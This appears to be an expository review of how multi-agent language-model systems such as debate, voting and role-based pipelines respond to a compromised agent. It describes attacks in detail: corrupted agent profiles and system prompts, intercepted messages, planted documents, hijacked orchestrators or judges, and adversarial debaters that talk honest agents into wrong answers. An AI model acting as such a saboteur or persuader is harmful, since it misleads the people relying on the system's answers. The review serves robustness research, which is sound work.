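# How multi-agent debate, self-consistency and role-playing frameworks behave when one agent is compromised

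## How these systems combine agents, and what a compromised agent can do

A multi-agent system built on language models is a program that gets one result from several agents. Each agent is a language model, called its backbone, with instructions, a context (the text it has received so far) and sometimes tools, such as web search or code execution. The agents exchange messages, and an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, turns their outputs into a single answer. Developers build these systems because several attempts at a problem, or several specialists working on parts of it, often do better than one model answering once.

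An agent is compromised when an adversary controls its instructions, its messages or the information it reads. Researchers also imitate this by making agents faulty on purpose. The other agents are honest, meaning they follow their assigned task, though they may still make mistakes. The damage one compromised agent does depends heavily on which agents read its messages and which one writes the final output. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes a system's topology, the pattern of which agents receive which messages, as a graph with an arrow wherever one agent's output is visible to another. Most systems in that review settle on an answer by majority vote, by consensus, or through a judge, an agent that reads the others' answers and chooses. Tillmann found few papers that compared multi-agent systems with each other; most used a single model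 as the baseline.

To see how the systems differ, suppose they are asked how many leap years there were from 1900 to 2000, inclusive. The answer is 25. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year, and anyone who forgets this gets 26. The coding version of the task is to write a function that counts the leap years between any two dates. The adversary wants the system to return 26.

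### Voting and debate

The simplest design has no communication at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, ran one model many times on the same question, with some randomness in each run, and kept the most common answer. The model writes out its reasoning first, a parser extracts the final answer, and the vote ignores the rest. With m samples giving answers a₁ to aₘ, the result is the answer a that maximises

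Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

which is just the number of samples that gave a. The main experiments used 40 samples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the largest PaLM model went from 56.5% correct with a single reasoning path to 74.4% with the vote.

Forty runs of the leap-year question might give 25 thirty-one times, 26 seven times and something else twice, so the system returns 25. No run reads another, and nothing checks the reasoning. Self-consistency uses samples where other designs use agents, so its equivalent of a compromised agent is a corrupted sample, meaning a run whose answer an adversary has altered or whose context contains a false statement. One corrupted sample in forty hardly matters here. A false statement in the prompt that all forty runs share is much more serious, because it leaves no clean samples to outvote the bad ones. Exposure is the share of samples or agents that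 receive false information, and comparisons between designs mean little unless it is equal.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that sample, adjusted for length. Accuracy barely changed (74.1%), because the model gave right and wrong reasoning about the same probability. Such weights would probably do little against a corrupted sample either. The method is also limited to answers that can be compared. Forty correct leap-year functions may differ in every line, so the coding version needs an extra test of agreement, such as running each function on the same dates.

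In multi-agent debate, agents read one another's answers before giving a final one. In the version described in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), each agent first answers alone, then receives the text of all the other answers and writes an updated one. Most of the experiments used three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among three agents got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. An agent that first answered 26 leap years would read two explanations of why 1900 does not count, and would quite likely change its answer.

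A compromised debater can use the same channel to mislead the others. It has one vote, like a corrupted sample, but every honest agent also reads its text before answering again. Du and colleagues found their agents relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback, and got better final answers from prompts that made them more stubborn. Some debates converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed. Debates don't always end in agreement, so they need a rule for disagreements that remain after the last round, and the simplest is a majority vote. For larger groups, the researchers had a model summarise the other agents' answers before passing them on. This shortens the text, but lets whoever controls the summary decide what every agent reads.

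*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced a quite different system called MAD. Many authors now use that abbreviation for multi-agent debate in general, so *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of debate methods, renames the system Div-MAD. The benchmark classes this system as adversarial debate and the method of Du and colleagues as collaborative.

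MAD has two debaters and a judge. The debaters speak in a fixed order and see the whole debate so far, and the negative debater has instructions to disagree with the affirmative one. If the affirmative debater answers 26, the negative debater has to find an objection, and 1900 is the obvious one. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a solution. If there is still no solution after the last round, the judge extracts an answer from the full transcript. On 200 arithmetic questions with misleading intuitive answers, GPT-3.5 alone scored 26.0%, self-consistency 29.5% and MAD 37.0%.

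A compromised debater has no vote, so it has to convince the judge while an opponent argues against it. But persistent dissent is normal in MAD, so the judge cannot treat it as a warning sign. The judge is the more valuable target, since a hostile judge can return 26 whatever the debaters wrote. Liang and colleagues found that, on translation, strong debaters with a weak judge did better than weak debaters with a strong judge (3.47 against 3.25 on a five-point human rating), but their weak judge was honest, so the result does not show how much damage a hostile one could do. They also found that the judge favoured the side running on the same backbone model as the judge.

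### Frameworks that divide the work into roles

In a role-based pipeline, agents with different jobs work in sequence, each building on the previous agent's output. Often only one agent does each job, so no other agent checks its work unless that is another agent's role.

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) describes the smallest case, which pairs an "AI user" that gives instructions with an "AI assistant" that carries them out. A human supplies an idea and two roles, such as a historian and a Python programmer, and a separate agent turns the idea into a concrete task. The user agent then gives one instruction at a time, such as writing a test for whether a year is a leap year, and the assistant replies with code. Both see the whole conversation, which ends when the user agent declares the task done or when it reaches 40 messages. The only regular check is the user agent's reading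 of the assistant's work, although developers can add a critic. For their evaluation, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 condense each conversation into one solution.

A compromised assistant can write the faulty function directly. A compromised user agent can instruct an honest assistant to write the wrong function and then accept the result. The division of authority is also unreliable. Even without an adversary, Li and colleagues saw conversations in which the assistant began to give instructions and the user agent followed them.

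*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) imitates a software company that follows written procedures. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a technical design, a project manager distributes tasks, an engineer writes the code and a quality-assurance (QA) engineer writes tests. They communicate through structured documents, partly to keep information from being distorted as it passes between agents. The documents go into a shared pool, and each role reads the kinds it subscribes to. Early versions missed errors during review, so the engineer also writes and runs unit tests, with up to three retries. This feedback raised the score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, by 5.4 percentage points.

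Whether testing catches an error depends on where the error enters. If the engineer's code counts 1900 as a leap year, a test that includes 1900 will expose the mistake. If the product manager's requirements define every fourth year as a leap year, the architect designs for that rule, the engineer implements it, and tests derived from the requirements pass. When a test fails, the engineer goes back to the requirements and the design, but no role is assigned to check the requirements against a calendar.

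*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) chooses its team for each task. A recruiter agent writes descriptions of the experts needed, the experts discuss the problem, and agents carry out the decision. An evaluator, either a human or another agent, then compares the result with the goal and can send the work back for another round, with a new team if necessary. The discussion takes one of two forms. In the horizontal form, every expert proposes an answer and a function merges them. In the vertical form, which the designers prefer for maths and software, a solver proposes an answer and revises it in response to reviewers' comments until the reviewers agree or the permitted revisions run out. The solver's last version is the final decision.

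So an honest solver can ignore a bad reviewer who insists on 26, and a compromised solver can ignore good reviewers until the limit, after which only the evaluator can stop it. In practice, honest solvers sometimes give in. On the maths benchmark MGSM, a GPT-3.5 group scored 80.8%, slightly below the 82.4% of a single agent in the same framework. Chen and colleagues traced roughly a tenth of the errors to agents that had the right answer and gave it up after wrong feedback from another agent. They did not see this with GPT-4. These runs did not include an attack, but the difference suggests that resistance to a bad agent depends on the underlying model as well as on the framework's design.

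AutoGen is a toolkit, and its users decide the topology. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoGen*, demonstrate several arrangements:

- In a two-agent chat, an assistant writes the leap-year function and a "user proxy" runs it and sends back the output or the error message.
- In a group chat, a manager picks the next speaker and broadcasts each reply to all participants.
- In a system for supply-chain questions, a Commander receives the user's question, asks a Writer for code, has a Safeguard check that the code is safe, runs it, and reports the Writer's interpretation of the results.

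On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, separating the Safeguard from the Writer raised the F1 score for spotting unsafe code, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by 8% with GPT-4 and 35% with GPT-3.5. But the Safeguard checks only for danger, so it could still approve code that is safe to run but wrong, such as a function that miscounts leap years.

| Design | Who sees what | Who checks whom | Who produces the final output |
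|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Each sample sees only the question | Nobody | A majority vote |
| Debate: revise, then vote | Every agent reads all the others' answers | Every agent compares the answers | The agents' common answer, or a vote |
| MAD | All read the whole debate | Debaters attack each other; the judge weighs both | The judge |
| CAMEL | Both agents read the whole conversation | The user agent reads the assistant's work | The assistant, until the user agent declares the task done |
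| MetaGPT | Each role reads the documents it subscribes to | Tests check the code | The engineer, after testing |
| AgentVerse, vertical form | Reviewers read the solver's proposal, and the solver reads their comments | Reviewers check the solver; an evaluator checks the result | The solver |
| AutoGen | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides |

A finding about AutoGen's robustness therefore always describes one configuration. *PsySafe*, a red-team study by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tested AutoGen as a planner and an assistant speaking in turn for three rounds, with no Commander or Safeguard. Findings about other frameworks need similar care. *PsySafe* assessed only the first three MetaGPT roles, which leaves out the engineer and the tests. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, by Huang, Zhou and colleagues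 (2025), adapted several frameworks to tasks their designers had not planned for. In its version of AgentVerse, a critic delivers the final output instead of the solver, so a faulty solver has less power than in the original.

According to *What is AutoGen?*, a guide from the software vendor Atlan, AutoGen has been in maintenance mode since October 2025, with fixes but no new features. The guide also lists AG2, a fork run by two of AutoGen's original authors. Microsoft (2026) names its Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen.

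### What the adversary controls

An attacker can compromise an agent by changing its instructions. Huang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite an agent's profile so that it kept its job but introduced errors that the other agents were unlikely to notice. Zhang and colleagues added hostile personality traits to an agent's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation begins. An agent altered in this way produces its own errors, can fit them to the conversation and can argue for them when challenged. However, it is somewhat unreliable at sabotage. Huang and colleagues report that faulty GPT-3.5 agents gradually lost track of their instructions and began to follow the other agents' requests for corrections.

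A hostile request from the human user has a similar effect on the agents that read it, and the designs also differ in which agents do. In Zhang and colleagues' CAMEL set-up, the agent that specifies the task stands between the user and the two main agents, so those two never read the user's words directly. In their AutoGen group chat, every agent reads the user's words.

An adversary can leave an agent honest and alter the messages it sends. Huang and colleagues built a tool that intercepts an agent's output and replaces a set share of it, by default a fifth of the lines in each message. Experimenters like this method because it lets them control how much of the output is replaced. If a reviewer complains about the leap-year function, the honest engineer will try to repair it, but the interceptor can corrupt the repair too.

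An adversary can plant a false document for an agent to read, without tampering with the agents or their messages. MetaGPT's product manager can search the web. One of the AutoGen applications answers questions from a document database, and its assistant can ask for more passages when the first ones do not contain the answer. Wu and colleagues did not attack this system, but an honest agent in it could retrieve a page that lists 1900 as a leap year and pass it on as evidence. If several agents read the same page, their agreement is no longer independent confirmation.

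The orchestrator is the most powerful position an attacker can control. It is the agent or program that assigns tasks and routes messages, and it often decides the final output too. A compromised Commander could run code that the Safeguard never saw, or report a number that the Writer never produced. A compromised group-chat manager could stop calling on the agent that objects to 26, and AgentVerse's recruiter could staff the team with experts whose descriptions already contain the error. Checks by ordinary agents offer little protection because their objections have to pass through the orchestrator. The judge in MAD assigns no tasks but has similar control over the result. Tillmann makes the general point that a judge gives a debate a clear ending but concentrates the decision in one place, where nothing balances a flaw or bias.

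### What counts as harm

The harm in the leap-year example is a wrong answer, which is the easiest kind of harm to measure. Researchers run the system with and without the compromised agent, check its output against an answer key or its code against tests, and report the loss of accuracy.

Harmful content is text that is dangerous whether or not it is correct, such as working malware. To measure it, researchers need a judge, usually another language model, and must decide which agents and rounds to count. Zhang and colleagues count a case as "process danger" if any agent behaves dangerously in any round, even if it later corrects itself, and as "joint danger" if all the agents do so in the same round. If only the compromised agent behaved dangerously, the case would count as process danger but not joint danger.

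A system needs tools to take an unauthorised action, such as deleting a file or sending private data to a stranger. In a 2023 comparison, Wu and colleagues list AutoGen and MetaGPT as able to execute code, and CAMEL and the two debate systems as unable to. They warn that letting agents change their surroundings, for example by installing packages, could be risky. A debate without tools cannot do this kind of damage unless another program acts on its answer.

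A defense against one harm may not prevent another. A majority vote can keep the wrong answer 26 out of the final output, but it does not remove dangerous text from a transcript that users or other programs can read, or restore a file that an agent has already deleted. Red-team studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the adversary reached its goal. Each study defines that goal for itself, so a 30% rate for wrong answers is not comparable to a 30% rate for deleted files.

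## What calculation predicts for votes, debates and pipelines

A wrong answer is the only one of these harms simple enough to predict with arithmetic. Suppose the leap-year question has two possible answers, 25 and 26. Each honest agent answers 25 with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and a compromised agent always answers 26. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows which effects follow from counting alone and which depend on how language models behave.

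### Votes

With three honest voters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total probability of 0.896. If one of the three is compromised, both honest voters must be right, and the probability falls to 0.8² = 0.64. With five voters, one of them compromised, at least three of the four honest voters must be right.

| System | All honest | One compromised |
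|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.800 | 0 |
| Three voters | 0.896 | 0.640 |
| Five voters | 0.942 | 0.819 |

Whether three voters with one compromised count as robust depends on the baseline. They are right far more often than a single compromised agent, which is never right, but less often than a single clean agent and 26 percentage points less often than three clean voters. A developer who knows that one agent in three is compromised, but not which, might compare the vote with picking an agent at random, which does worse than the vote and is right 53% of the time. Five voters with one compromised are right more often than any other group or single agent here except three or five clean voters.

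Adding voters offsets a compromised agent less easily when the honest agents are less accurate. If honest agents are right only 60% of the time, a majority vote of five agents with one compromised is right 47.5% of the time, which is worse than one honest agent alone. In a very large group, the majority is right as long as correct honest votes exceed half of all votes, so the share of compromised voters has to stay below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is an honest voter's accuracy. That limit is 37.5% at p = 0.8 but only about 17% at p = 0.6.

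Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version for honest voters. If N independent voters are each right with probability p above one half, the majority is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²).

For 40 voters at p = 0.8, the bound guarantees more than 0.999. For five it guarantees only 0.59, far below the true 0.942, so it is not much use for the small groups that most debate systems run. They also show that with more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most probable one, even if its probability is below half. The two-option example is therefore a hard case, because every mistake is a vote for the adversary's answer. These results assume independent errors, so they don't cover a false premise that every sample shares.

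### Pipelines

A role-based pipeline usually has no second answer to outvote a bad one, so the result depends on whether a later agent notices the error. If k honest agents check the work afterwards, and each independently catches the error with probability c, the error survives with probability (1 − c)ᵏ. At c = 0.5, an error checked by three agents survives one time in eight. If the last agent introduces the error, k is zero and the error always survives.

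Honest agents in a pipeline also make mistakes. If three agents work in sequence, and each gets its own part right with probability 0.8 and repairs half of the errors it inherits, the final product is correct with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.684. If one agent instead always inserts an error and never repairs any, the probability falls to 0.54 when that agent is first, 0.36 when it is second and 0 when it is third. The attacker's position can therefore matter more than anything else about the attack, although it makes no difference in a vote. These probabilities aren't comparable with the voting figures, because 0.8 is now the accuracy on one part of the job.

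The formula's main weakness is that c depends on where a mistake enters. In MetaGPT, c may be high for an engineer's mistake about 1900, but it is close to zero if the same mistake is in the requirements, so four later roles would add almost no protection. Sending work back doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose a tester catches each faulty version half the time and a compromised engineer has three retries. If the engineer disguises the error differently in each version, at least one of the four gets through with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The spread of an error is harder to predict in a network than in a chain because it depends on the whole pattern of connections.

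### One round of debate

Debate lets voters change their minds before they vote. Say that an honest agent with the right answer gives it up with probability q, and one with the wrong answer corrects it with probability r. After one round, individual accuracy is

p′ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r.

This is higher than p only if r(1 − p) exceeds qp. If the agents' errors are still independent after the round, raising each agent's accuracy also raises the majority's, so the same condition determines whether debate beats the vote. At p = 0.8, r has to be more than four times q, because there are four right agents to mislead for every wrong one to correct. At p = 0.95, it has to be more than nineteen times q, so debate helps weak agents more than strong ones.

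With q = 0.05 and r = 0.5, each debater's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.86, and a vote among three debaters is right 94.7% of the time instead of 89.6%. With q = 0.2 and r = 0.4, each debater's accuracy falls to 0.72, and the vote is right 80.9% of the time.

If one of three debaters is compromised, both honest ones have to finish with the right answer for the group to be right. If the compromised agent persuades nobody, this happens with probability 0.86² = 0.74, compared with 0.64 for a plain vote. But if its arguments raise q to 0.25 and lower r to 0.3, the probability drops to 0.44. Whether debate does better than voting under attack therefore depends on q and r, which can't be found by calculation alone.

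The independence assumption is also much harder to defend here than for votes, because the agents have just read each other's messages. Suppose each of three honest agents adopts the majority answer from the first round. Individual accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.896, which easily satisfies the condition on q and r, but the group's answer is the same as it would have been without the debate. A rise in the average agent's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a debate has helped the group.

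### Why debate may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues model debate as counting, with each agent keeping a tally of points for every possible answer. For example, an agent with four points for the answer 25 and one for 26 answers 25 with probability 0.8. The tally sets the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws its answer probabilities. After each round, the agent adds one point for every answer it has seen, including its own.

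If an agent's tally adds up to A points and it sees n answers, its expected belief in the right answer after the round is

(A·p + Σ pⱼ) / (A + n),

where p is its present belief and the pⱼ are the beliefs of the agents whose answers it sees. When those beliefs average p, the expression reduces to p. Three agents with the tally above expect 2.4 new points for 25 out of 3, which gives 6.4/8, or 0.8 again. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. In any particular debate belief may rise or fall, but on average the exchange makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be right.

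The result assumes symmetry, meaning that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from. This holds when all agents start alike and see every answer. It can fail when they are connected in a line or a ring, because they don't all see the same answers.

The theorem is about individual accuracy, but debate can also change the accuracy of the vote. In the example, three honest agents are right 89.6% of the time if they vote immediately and 88.4% if they vote after one round of debate. Their average individual accuracy is still 80%, but all three have added the same points to their tallies, so they are more likely to be wrong together when the first answers were bad.

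The experimental results mostly match the prediction. With five agents on seven benchmarks, majority voting averaged 76.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% for Llama 3.1-8B, while the best debate arrangement averaged 73.8% and 69.9%. Choi and colleagues describe individual accuracy over the rounds as essentially flat, which is true of some benchmarks but overstates the theory's fit on others. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth, which looks like a real downward drift that the symmetric model doesn't explain.

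They also suggest that earlier work may have found larger gains from debate partly because of errors in extracting the agents' answers. On GSM8K, Qwen scored 94.0% by voting and 88.7% by debate when they asked agents to state the final answer in a fixed format. With the answer-extraction method that Du and colleagues used, voting scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%.

### An agent that never updates

A compromised agent that always answers 26 breaks the symmetry condition. Choi and colleagues don't treat this case, so what follows is a derivation from their update rule. Let n agents all see each other's answers, with n − 1 honest ones who share the belief p. The compromised agent contributes zero to the sum, and the expected belief of an honest agent after one round is

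p × (1 − 1/(A + n)).

The loss is small but recurs every round, with A growing by n each time. In the three-agent example, expected accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.7, then 0.64, then 0.59. The product of these factors tends to zero, so in a long enough debate one agent that never changes its answer moves all the others to that answer, though the later stages are slow. If the honest agents had 50 points in their tallies instead of five, their expected accuracy would still be 0.76 after three rounds. A larger group also weakens the effect.

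Even one round of debate makes the attacked group's final decision much less reliable. The probability that both honest agents are right is 0.64 if they vote immediately and 0.495 if they debate first. This is a drop of more than fourteen percentage points, compared with about one point for the clean group.

The model counts answers and ignores the reasons given for them, so a persuasive agent could do more harm than predicted, and an obviously foolish one less. In the model, honest agents also never notice that one participant repeats itself whatever the others write, but real agents might notice and discount its answers.

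Choi and colleagues tested the opposite case by locking each agent's answer once it was correct, while wrong answers could still change. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary debate. The method can't be deployed because it needs the answer key, but the result shows how strongly agents that don't change their answers can steer a debate.

### Conditions under which debate can beat a vote

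Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In their model an agent infers which interpretation of the task is correct, and they call an interpretation a latent concept. For the leap-year question, one concept might be the full calendar rule and another the rule that every fourth year counts. An agent reads the other responses as evidence about the concept and then answers accordingly. They prove that the debated answer is right more often than the initial majority vote, provided that:

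- the true concept leads to correct answers more often than any other;
- the task itself is more probable under the true concept;
- no agent rules out any concept from the start;
- responses are independent of each other once the concept is fixed;
- at least one initial response fits the true concept better than any false one.

The last condition gives debate its advantage. One agent that remembers the exception for 1900 can supply an argument that the others recognise as better than their own, even though its answer would have lost a vote. In Choi's model, that agent's answer would count the same as any other.

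With three honest agents at p = 0.8, at least one starts with the right answer 99.2% of the time, and with one compromised, 96% of the time. So the starting condition is easy to meet on questions of this difficulty. An adversary breaks the independence assumption because it can write its message in reply to the others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail if agents copy or refer to one another, which debating agents often do.

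A debate that starts correctly can also end with the wrong answer. In the formula, an agent multiplies together the probabilities of the responses under each concept. If an undecided agent reads two honest explanations, each four times as probable under the true rule as under the false one, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of the true rule. A fabricated citation that looks twenty times as probable under the false rule then changes the odds to 4 to 5, so the agent leans towards 26. This is again a derivation with invented likelihoods, but it shows that debate can amplify a convincing falsehood by the same mechanism that amplifies a good argument.

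Debate's measured advantage over voting is modest. Hu and colleagues ran seven agents for up to ten rounds, mostly on tasks of judging other models' answers. Debate scored higher than voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lower in six, and the same in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained four points on LLMBar, a test of judging whether answers follow instructions, while Llama 3.1-8B lost almost eight on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks. Many of the other differences are smaller than their standard errors. By the second round on JudgeBench, another judging benchmark, the seven agents in most groups were either all right or all wrong, so a final vote could not correct the groups that were wrong.

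*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two theories are compatible, because debate is neutral when agents are symmetric and corrective when one agent has distinctly better information. Its system therefore starts with one leader and consults other agents only when the leader's token probabilities suggest uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the paper reports 65.2% for this system, 62.7% for voting and 62.1% for debate. The proof that consultation helps assumes that when no peer has a correct lead, the leader ends up no worse than if it had answered alone. That assumption is reasonable for honest peers, but a compromised peer would try to make it false, and the system would consult that peer exactly when the leader is unsure.

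Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, propose two other ways out of neutrality. One is to choose more varied first answers, which makes it more likely that one is correct. The other is for agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. This shifts belief towards the truth if more confident answers are more often correct, and Zhu and colleagues train their agents to achieve this. But a compromised agent can claim a 10 every time. In the tally model, one round lowers the honest agents' expected accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7 if they count its answer once, and to 0.47 if they count it five times because of that claim.

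### The Byzantine bound, and agreement on a wrong answer

Computer scientists studied groups with dishonest members long before language models. In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* how loyal generals who communicate by messenger can agree on a plan when other generals are traitors. They proved that, with ordinary messages, reaching agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals, so a group that may contain one traitor needs at least four members.

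In a group of three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. The first receives "attack", but the second reports an order to retreat. The first cannot tell whether the commander sent conflicting orders or the second lieutenant is lying, because he sees the same messages in both cases. With a fourth general, the three lieutenants can compare the orders they received and follow the majority, which defeats a single traitor whether the traitor is the commander or a lieutenant.

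The proof assumes that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that a missing message can be detected. The solution for 3f + 1 generals also assumes that every general can write directly to every other. The problem is hard mainly because a traitor can still tell different generals different things. Unforgeable signatures make the problem solvable for any number of traitors.

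So this well-known bound applies to fewer language-model systems than one might expect. In self-consistency, a program collects the votes, and if that program is trustworthy, the voters don't need to reach agreement among themselves. In a debate where a program shows every agent the same text, a compromised agent can't send conflicting versions to different agents. The bound matters when agents pass messages privately, without a trusted orchestrator to relay them. Algorithms that filter out suspect answers rely on related thresholds, which have their own assumptions.

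Even where the bound applies, it guarantees only that the honest agents agree, and the answer they agree on can still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they didn't define "bad". They reasoned that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. That reasoning may work for a choice between attack and retreat, but on a factual question one of the two answers is wrong. With four agents, one of them compromised, and each honest agent right with probability p = 0.8, all three honest agents are right only 51% of the time. Another 38% of the time two are right, the vote ties at two each, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. In the remaining 10% the majority answer is 26, which is wrong, and every honest agent accepts it even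 if the protocol works perfectly.

A loyal general in the proof also follows a fixed algorithm, so no argument can turn one into a traitor. An honest debater, however, can accept a false argument and repeat it to the others, so one compromised agent may produce several wrong votes even though the f in the formula is still one.

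## Experiments that place a persuader in a debate

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, were among the first to test whether honest debaters accept a false argument and repeat it. They used Du and colleagues' debate method with three agents and three rounds, the first of which consisted of the agents' independent answers. They gave one agent a wrong answer to each question, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round to stick to that answer. The other two agents had ordinary instructions and no warning about the persuader.

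The questions came from four multiple-choice sets: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from school maths to law; TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions; MedMCQA, from medical entrance exams; and Scalr, on Supreme Court cases. The researchers drew 100 questions at random from each set and ran the test five times. They tested five models, and in each debate the adversary and the honest agents used the same model. The adversary generally lowered the accuracy of the final vote by 10 to almost 40 percentage points, with the smallest drop for GPT-4o.

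One debate was about why C and C++ programs are prone to buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Both honest agents started with the right answer, that some standard functions don't check the length of a text. The adversary argued for a wrong answer about external memory. One honest agent switched to it in the second round. The other then faced two agents with the same wrong answer and switched in the third round.

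### How much of the loss is persuasion

The adversary's own vote counts in this experiment, so the headline figure combines the effect of that vote with the effect of persuading other agents. As calculated earlier, one bad vote in three can lower accuracy by about 26 points without persuading anyone, and Amayuelas and colleagues get the same figure in an appendix.

They therefore add two measures of what happens during the debate. One is the change in the majority vote's accuracy between the first round and the last. The other is agreement with the adversary, the share of the other agents that give the same answer as the adversary. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, the adversary is probably persuading the others. The study also gives the accuracy of the honest agents alone, a cleaner measure because it excludes the adversary's vote. The table shows each figure in the first and last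 rounds, in per cent.

| Model and questions | Honest agents right | Majority vote right | Agreement with adversary | Adversary right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 55.5 → 28.3 | 47.2 → 21.6 | 22.7 → 62.8 | 6.8 → 11.0 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 61.6 → 33.5 | 55.6 → 26.0 | 32.5 → 60.0 | 18.2 → 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 66.6 → 65.3 | 57.4 → 60.0 | 33.6 → 23.2 | 11.2 → 4.4 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 85.0 → 83.5 | 81.0 → 75.0 | 33.5 → 23.5 | 33.0 → 16.0 |

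The honest GPT-3.5 agents lost about half of their correct answers in two exchanges, and most ended up agreeing with the adversary. The adversary hardly swayed the honest GPT-4o agents, and their accuracy on Scalr rose from 70.0% to 74.9%.

The last column matters for GPT-4o, whose majority vote lost six points on MMLU although the honest agents lost only 1.5. The likely reason is that the adversary's own vote got worse. In the first round it answered a third of the questions correctly, against its instructions, but by the last round it did so only half as often. This also explains at least part of the fall in agreement, since the honest agents had given many of the same correct answers.

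Each model argued only against copies of itself, so the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o could arise because GPT-4o is harder to persuade, less willing to act as an adversary, or both. GPT-4o can still be persuaded. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested it with no other agents present on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3% after three turns of misleading arguments.

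Better arguments also made some difference. When Amayuelas and colleagues had the adversary draft several arguments and send the one that a model rated most convincing, the accuracy of GPT-4o's vote on TruthfulQA fell by five points between the first and last rounds instead of rising by 2.6. Running up to nine rounds did not help the honest agents recover, because those that had switched to the wrong answer tended to keep it. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy each round. Warning the honest agents that someone might try to mislead them helped some models and not others. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in *When collaboration fails* (2026), finding that more agents, more rounds and simple warnings do not reliably prevent the damage.

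### Honest debaters also mislead each other

Some of the loss might have occurred without an adversary. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among three honest agents, in ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate on MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. Many of the changes were smaller than their margins of error, but some were large. With one Llama agent and two Mistral agents, accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. With three GPT-4o-mini agents, it changed by less than a point on every benchmark.

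Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. In the notation used earlier, qp was larger than r(1 − p). An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. That fits the buffer-overflow debate, where the first agent to switch left the second one isolated. Wynn and colleagues also told agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not reduce the harmful switches and in many cases increased them.

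Other work on honest debate finds the same weakness. In *SLMJury* (2026), three agents based on the small model Qwen3-4B debated their verdicts on other models' answers. When they initially disagreed, the correct agent gave in to wrong arguments 35–40% of the time. Overall accuracy fell by less than a point because the agents agreed from the start in most debates. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measures q and r directly, as the vulnerability rate and recovery rate. It also includes a control group of agents that revise their answers without reading anyone else's. The control group tended to improve from round to round, while the effect of debate varied with the model.

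An estimate of the adversary's effect should therefore subtract the accuracy that honest agents lose by debating each other. The two main studies can be roughly compared on MMLU for Llama models with eight billion parameters, since both gave the agents two chances to revise. With an adversary, the vote's accuracy fell by 25 points between the first answers and the last (44.2% to 18.8%), compared with about four points for three honest agents (61.6% to 57.8%). The studies used different versions of Llama and different prompts, but the gap between the two drops is too large for honest mistakes to explain most of the larger one.

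### An insider trained to persuade

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed an insider trained to persuade in a debate with three honest agents, which ran on the open model Qwen3.5-9B. The insider argued for a wrong answer that the researchers had assigned, and only the honest agents' final answers counted toward the result. The test used 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, with 1,200 debates per condition. The researchers also ran five earlier attacks against the same group.

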